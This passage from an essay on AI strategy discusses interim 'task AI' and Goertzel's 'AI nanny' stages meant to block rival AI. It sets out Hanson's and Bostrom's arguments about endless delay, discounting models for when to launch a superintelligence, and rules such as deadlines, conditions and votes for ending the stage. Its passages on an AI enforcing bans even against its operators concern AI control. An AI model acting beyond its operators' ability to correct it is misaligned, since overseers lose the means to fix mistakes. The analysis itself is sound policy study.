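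But competition has a poor moral record. It rewards beliefs that help people win, and slave plantations competed very successfully. The argument also applies mainly to a stage that freezes growth. If the task AI blocked only rival AI, trade, science and politics would continue to punish at least some mistakes.

A very helpful task AI might still change how people form their values. Many people devote themselves to a moral cause because something terrible is happening. If the AI helped end malaria and extreme poverty, people who grew up afterward would not witness either and might come to care about different things, for better or worse.

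### Replies to Hanson

Defenders of the long reflection mostly reply to Hanson that an endless debate would be bad, but better than extinction or a future in which competing digital minds give up everything humans care about. Hanson would prefer even an unregulated economy of brain emulations to an endless reflection. His critics attribute this to a difference in values, and he has said that such an economy would probably contain more of what he values than our world does.

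Some defenders would allow changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse. Hanson replied that people could reverse almost anything short of extinction if they devoted enough resources to it, so the rule would need a limit on the resources a reversal could require. Setting that limit is a serious problem for a society trying to keep every option open, but less so for an interim stage with a short list of forbidden acts. Almost any such list would include launching an AI without an off switch and sending out colony ships that nobody could call back.

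Another reply is that static societies are normal. Human technology barely changed for tens of thousands of years, and many people today vote against change whenever they can. This makes it more believable that humanity could sustain a pause, but also more likely that the pause would become permanent.

Other people expect a pause to collapse because nobody will give up a technology that plainly benefits them. A society that has paid for research into ageing is unlikely to spend the next thousand years forbidding people to live past 120. But in the two-stage plan, the task AI would enforce the ban on rival AI no matter how impatient people became.

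### How a wait gets extended

A temporary stage could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares repeated postponement to someone who has resolved to swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. A constant discount rate could explain this only if the swimmer discounted the future by about 50 per cent a minute, and someone with that rate would care about almost nothing an hour away. A better explanation is that people discount very steeply over the near future and much less steeply beyond it.

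Suppose the operators count everything after today at half its value. The danger makes launching feel like an immediate loss of 6, and the later benefits are worth 10. If they launch today, the benefits count for only 5, so the total is −1 and they hold back. If they launch next year, the loss counts for 3 and the benefits for 5, so the total is +2 and they sincerely plan to do it. When next year comes, they face the same figures as today and put it off again.

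Bostrom points out that much the same can happen even if every individual is consistent. The people who decide are usually neither very old nor very sick, so it may suit them to wait decades, and by then new people with their own reasons for delay have taken their place.

For example, suppose a leader is 50 and sure to live to 80 without the AI. She discounts the future at 3 per cent a year and faces a launch risk that has stopped falling at 10 per cent. Using Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years of life after a successful launch, launching now is worth about 29 discounted years to her. Waiting until she is 80 is worth about 32, because she gets thirty safe years first. By then her successor is 50 and faces the same calculation. If life after the launch were twice as good as life before it, both would launch at once, so the danger of endless delay is greatest when the people in charge are already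 comfortable.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay if several groups could launch. He worries more about a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. A pivotal act would create this situation.

Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it grew out of a political movement that stigmatised superintelligence than if officials adopted it for practical reasons. A worldwide ban would add to this risk, because there would be no country where development continued and people could see the results.

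Temporary measures have a mixed record. In the comments under Althaus's *LINK* (2011), a forum post about a similar proposal, Richard Kennaway gave the example of British income tax. Robert Peel introduced it in 1842 as a temporary measure, and although it expires every year, Parliament has always renewed it. But Parliament had abolished an earlier income tax in 1816, against the government's wishes, once the war with Napoleon was over. Taxpayers could see that the war had ended, whereas the danger from rival AIs has no such visible end because somebody could always build one.

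### How the chance of permanence shortens the best wait

In the earlier example, the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the background risk h is 0.1 per cent a year, and the best wait is 29 years. Now add a yearly chance q that the stage becomes permanent, and treat this as being as bad as extinction. The yearly chance of losing the future rises from h to h + q, so the best wait becomes

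t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(h + q + r) / (h + q)]

If q is 1 per cent, people should launch when the risk has fallen to 0.011 / 0.116, or about 9.5 per cent. That takes only 7 years.

| Yearly chance of permanence | Best wait | Launch risk at that point | Chance of a good outcome | Chance if people wait 29 years anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 years | 0.9% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 1.9% | 93.8% | 93.5% |
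| 0.5% | 12 years | 5.4% | 87.8% | 83.2% |
| 1% | 7 years | 9.5% | 83.7% | 72.0% |
| 2% | 1.8 years | 16.6% | 80.4% | 53.9% |

An immediate launch has an 80 per cent chance of success. So if the interim stage has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming permanent, a plan to wait 29 years is worse than not waiting at all. If the yearly chance is above about 2.5 per cent, it is best to launch at once.

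Nobody knows the real value of q, which depends on who the operators are. A permanent stage is also not necessarily as bad as extinction. If it were half as good as a successful launch and q were 1 per cent a year, the best wait would be about 13 years. People alive now would die at the usual age if the stage became permanent. In Bostrom's basic model, a q of 1 per cent shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to about 6.9 if the launch risk starts at 50 per cent.

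The chance of permanence is also unlikely to be the same every year. Habits take time to form, as do institutions with an interest in their own survival. Suppose there is no chance of permanence for the first 20 years and a 1 per cent yearly chance after that. People should then launch in year 20, with a 95.6 per cent chance of success. This is almost as good as if permanence were impossible, so the operators would lose very little by ending the stage before the danger begins, provided they could tell when that was.

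### Fixed dates

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a mildly superhuman AI that would watch over the world, prevent dangerous technology and hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. This "nanny" would act more independently than a task AI but serve a similar purpose. Goertzel says the 200-year limit is somewhat arbitrary.

If nobody is ready when the 200 years are up, Goertzel suggests running the nanny again for another couple of hundred, so his deadline does not guarantee that the stage would end. If people finish the work after 20 years, they still have to wait another 180. Goertzel sees no great harm in this, because the nanny would keep everyone alive and comfortable. But at a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, those 180 years carry a 16 per cent chance of catastrophe, nearly as much as the launch risk at the start of the 29-year example.

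One commenter on Althaus's post noticed that Goertzel's orders for the nanny conflict. It must block any technology that threatens its work, but the more intelligent AI meant to replace it is such a technology, and people would have to build prototypes first. Another commenter suggested blocking only unauthorised research. That would resolve the conflict, but whoever authorises research could then delay the handover by refusing permission.

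A fixed date may also force a launch before the work is done. Suppose the law sets the launch for year 29, but safety work lowers the risk by only 2 per cent a year instead of 10. The launch then carries an 11 per cent risk, and the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is 86 per cent. At that pace the best wait would be about 72 years, but waiting that long would raise the chance of survival to only 89 per cent, a gain of less than three percentage points. Bad news just before the deadline is much more serious. If tests in year 29 revealed a 60 per cent risk, and ten more years of work could cut it to 21 per cent, launching on schedule would be reckless.

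### Conditions and votes

The delay could instead last until people meet certain conditions, an option that TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg mention alongside a fixed date in *Nanny AI*. This would let the operators respond to bad news, but they might never meet a badly chosen condition. If they promise to launch once the risk is below 1 per cent, they would reach that level after about 28 years in the 29-year example, but they would never reach it if 3 of the original 20 percentage points were impossible to remove.

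A condition based on progress avoids this problem. The operators could promise to launch once the dangers of waiting another year would lower the odds of success by more than the year's work would raise them. If progress stops, the condition is met. For moral questions, they could check whether people are still changing their minds in response to arguments, and agree beforehand on a compromise to use if people stop changing their minds but still disagree. But stalled research would trigger a launch at whatever risk remained, even 20 per cent. Someone eager to launch could also bring the date forward by cutting the research budget, and people may stop changing their minds because they have become dogmatic.

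Regular votes would give a say to the old and the sick, whom the operators might otherwise overlook. But the result would depend on the majority required. If a launch needs two thirds of the vote, just over a third of voters can block it forever, while if continuing to wait needs two thirds, a minority of that size can force a launch that everyone else considers suicidal. A simple majority avoids both extremes but could swing after a single frightening accident or exciting cure.

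If voters refused to renew the stage and the task AI then stopped suppressing its rivals, the race to build AI would resume. Voters would be so afraid of this that they might renew the stage every time, as Parliament renews the income tax. Under a milder rule, a vote against renewal would replace the operators but keep the ban. This would prevent a single group from postponing the launch indefinitely, though the new group might be less competent and would face the same temptations.

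Extensions could also get shorter. If the stage starts with 20 years and each extension may last at most half as long as the period before it, the total cannot exceed 40 years. People would have some time to respond to bad news, but they would still face a final deadline and might have to launch a system they did not trust.

All these rules need someone to enforce them. A constitution that is difficult but possible to amend would be safer than rules the operators can change at will, provided they could not ignore it. The operators could order the task AI to enforce a rule even against them, but then nobody could correct a mistake in the rule. Goertzel acknowledges that someone could find a fatal flaw in his plan shortly after the nanny had started work, when it would be too late to undo.
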